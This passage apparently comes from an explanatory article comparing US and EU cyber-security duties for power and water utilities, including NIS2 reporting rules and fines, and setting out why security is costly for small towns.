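Defensive duties vary widely by an operator's industry and size. Large American power companies must follow security standards for the high-voltage grid and can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation, but the standards largely do not cover many local distributors. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, prepare an emergency plan, and review both every five years. Braham, the Minnesota town whose pump stopped in July, is well below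 that threshold. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cyber security to states' routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued.

The European Union's NIS2 directive is stricter. It covers energy, drinking water and many other services, and generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They must manage their cyber risks, give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. For the most important organisations, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive excludes most small waterworks unless a government decides they are critical.

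Neither set of duties depends on whether the attacker is a state. That is sensible for an operator who can't tell who is attacking, but it also means a utility gets no extra money when a foreign government targets it. In *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*, Snape (2026) reports that many smaller utilities have limited budgets and ageing equipment, and that some underestimate how attractive they are to attackers. Normal security scans may also miss the mobile-phone modems and contractors' connections through which attackers can reach the utilities' controls.

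Size matters because a small utility has fewer customers to share the cost of security. If a security engineer costs $120,000 a year, each customer in a town with 700 water customers would have to pay about $171 a year, compared with 40 cents in a city with 300,000. If 20 towns of that size shared the engineer, the cost would fall to about $9 a customer. But the towns might then end up with similar equipment set up in the same way, and similarities like these may have helped the July hackers lock out one utility after another.
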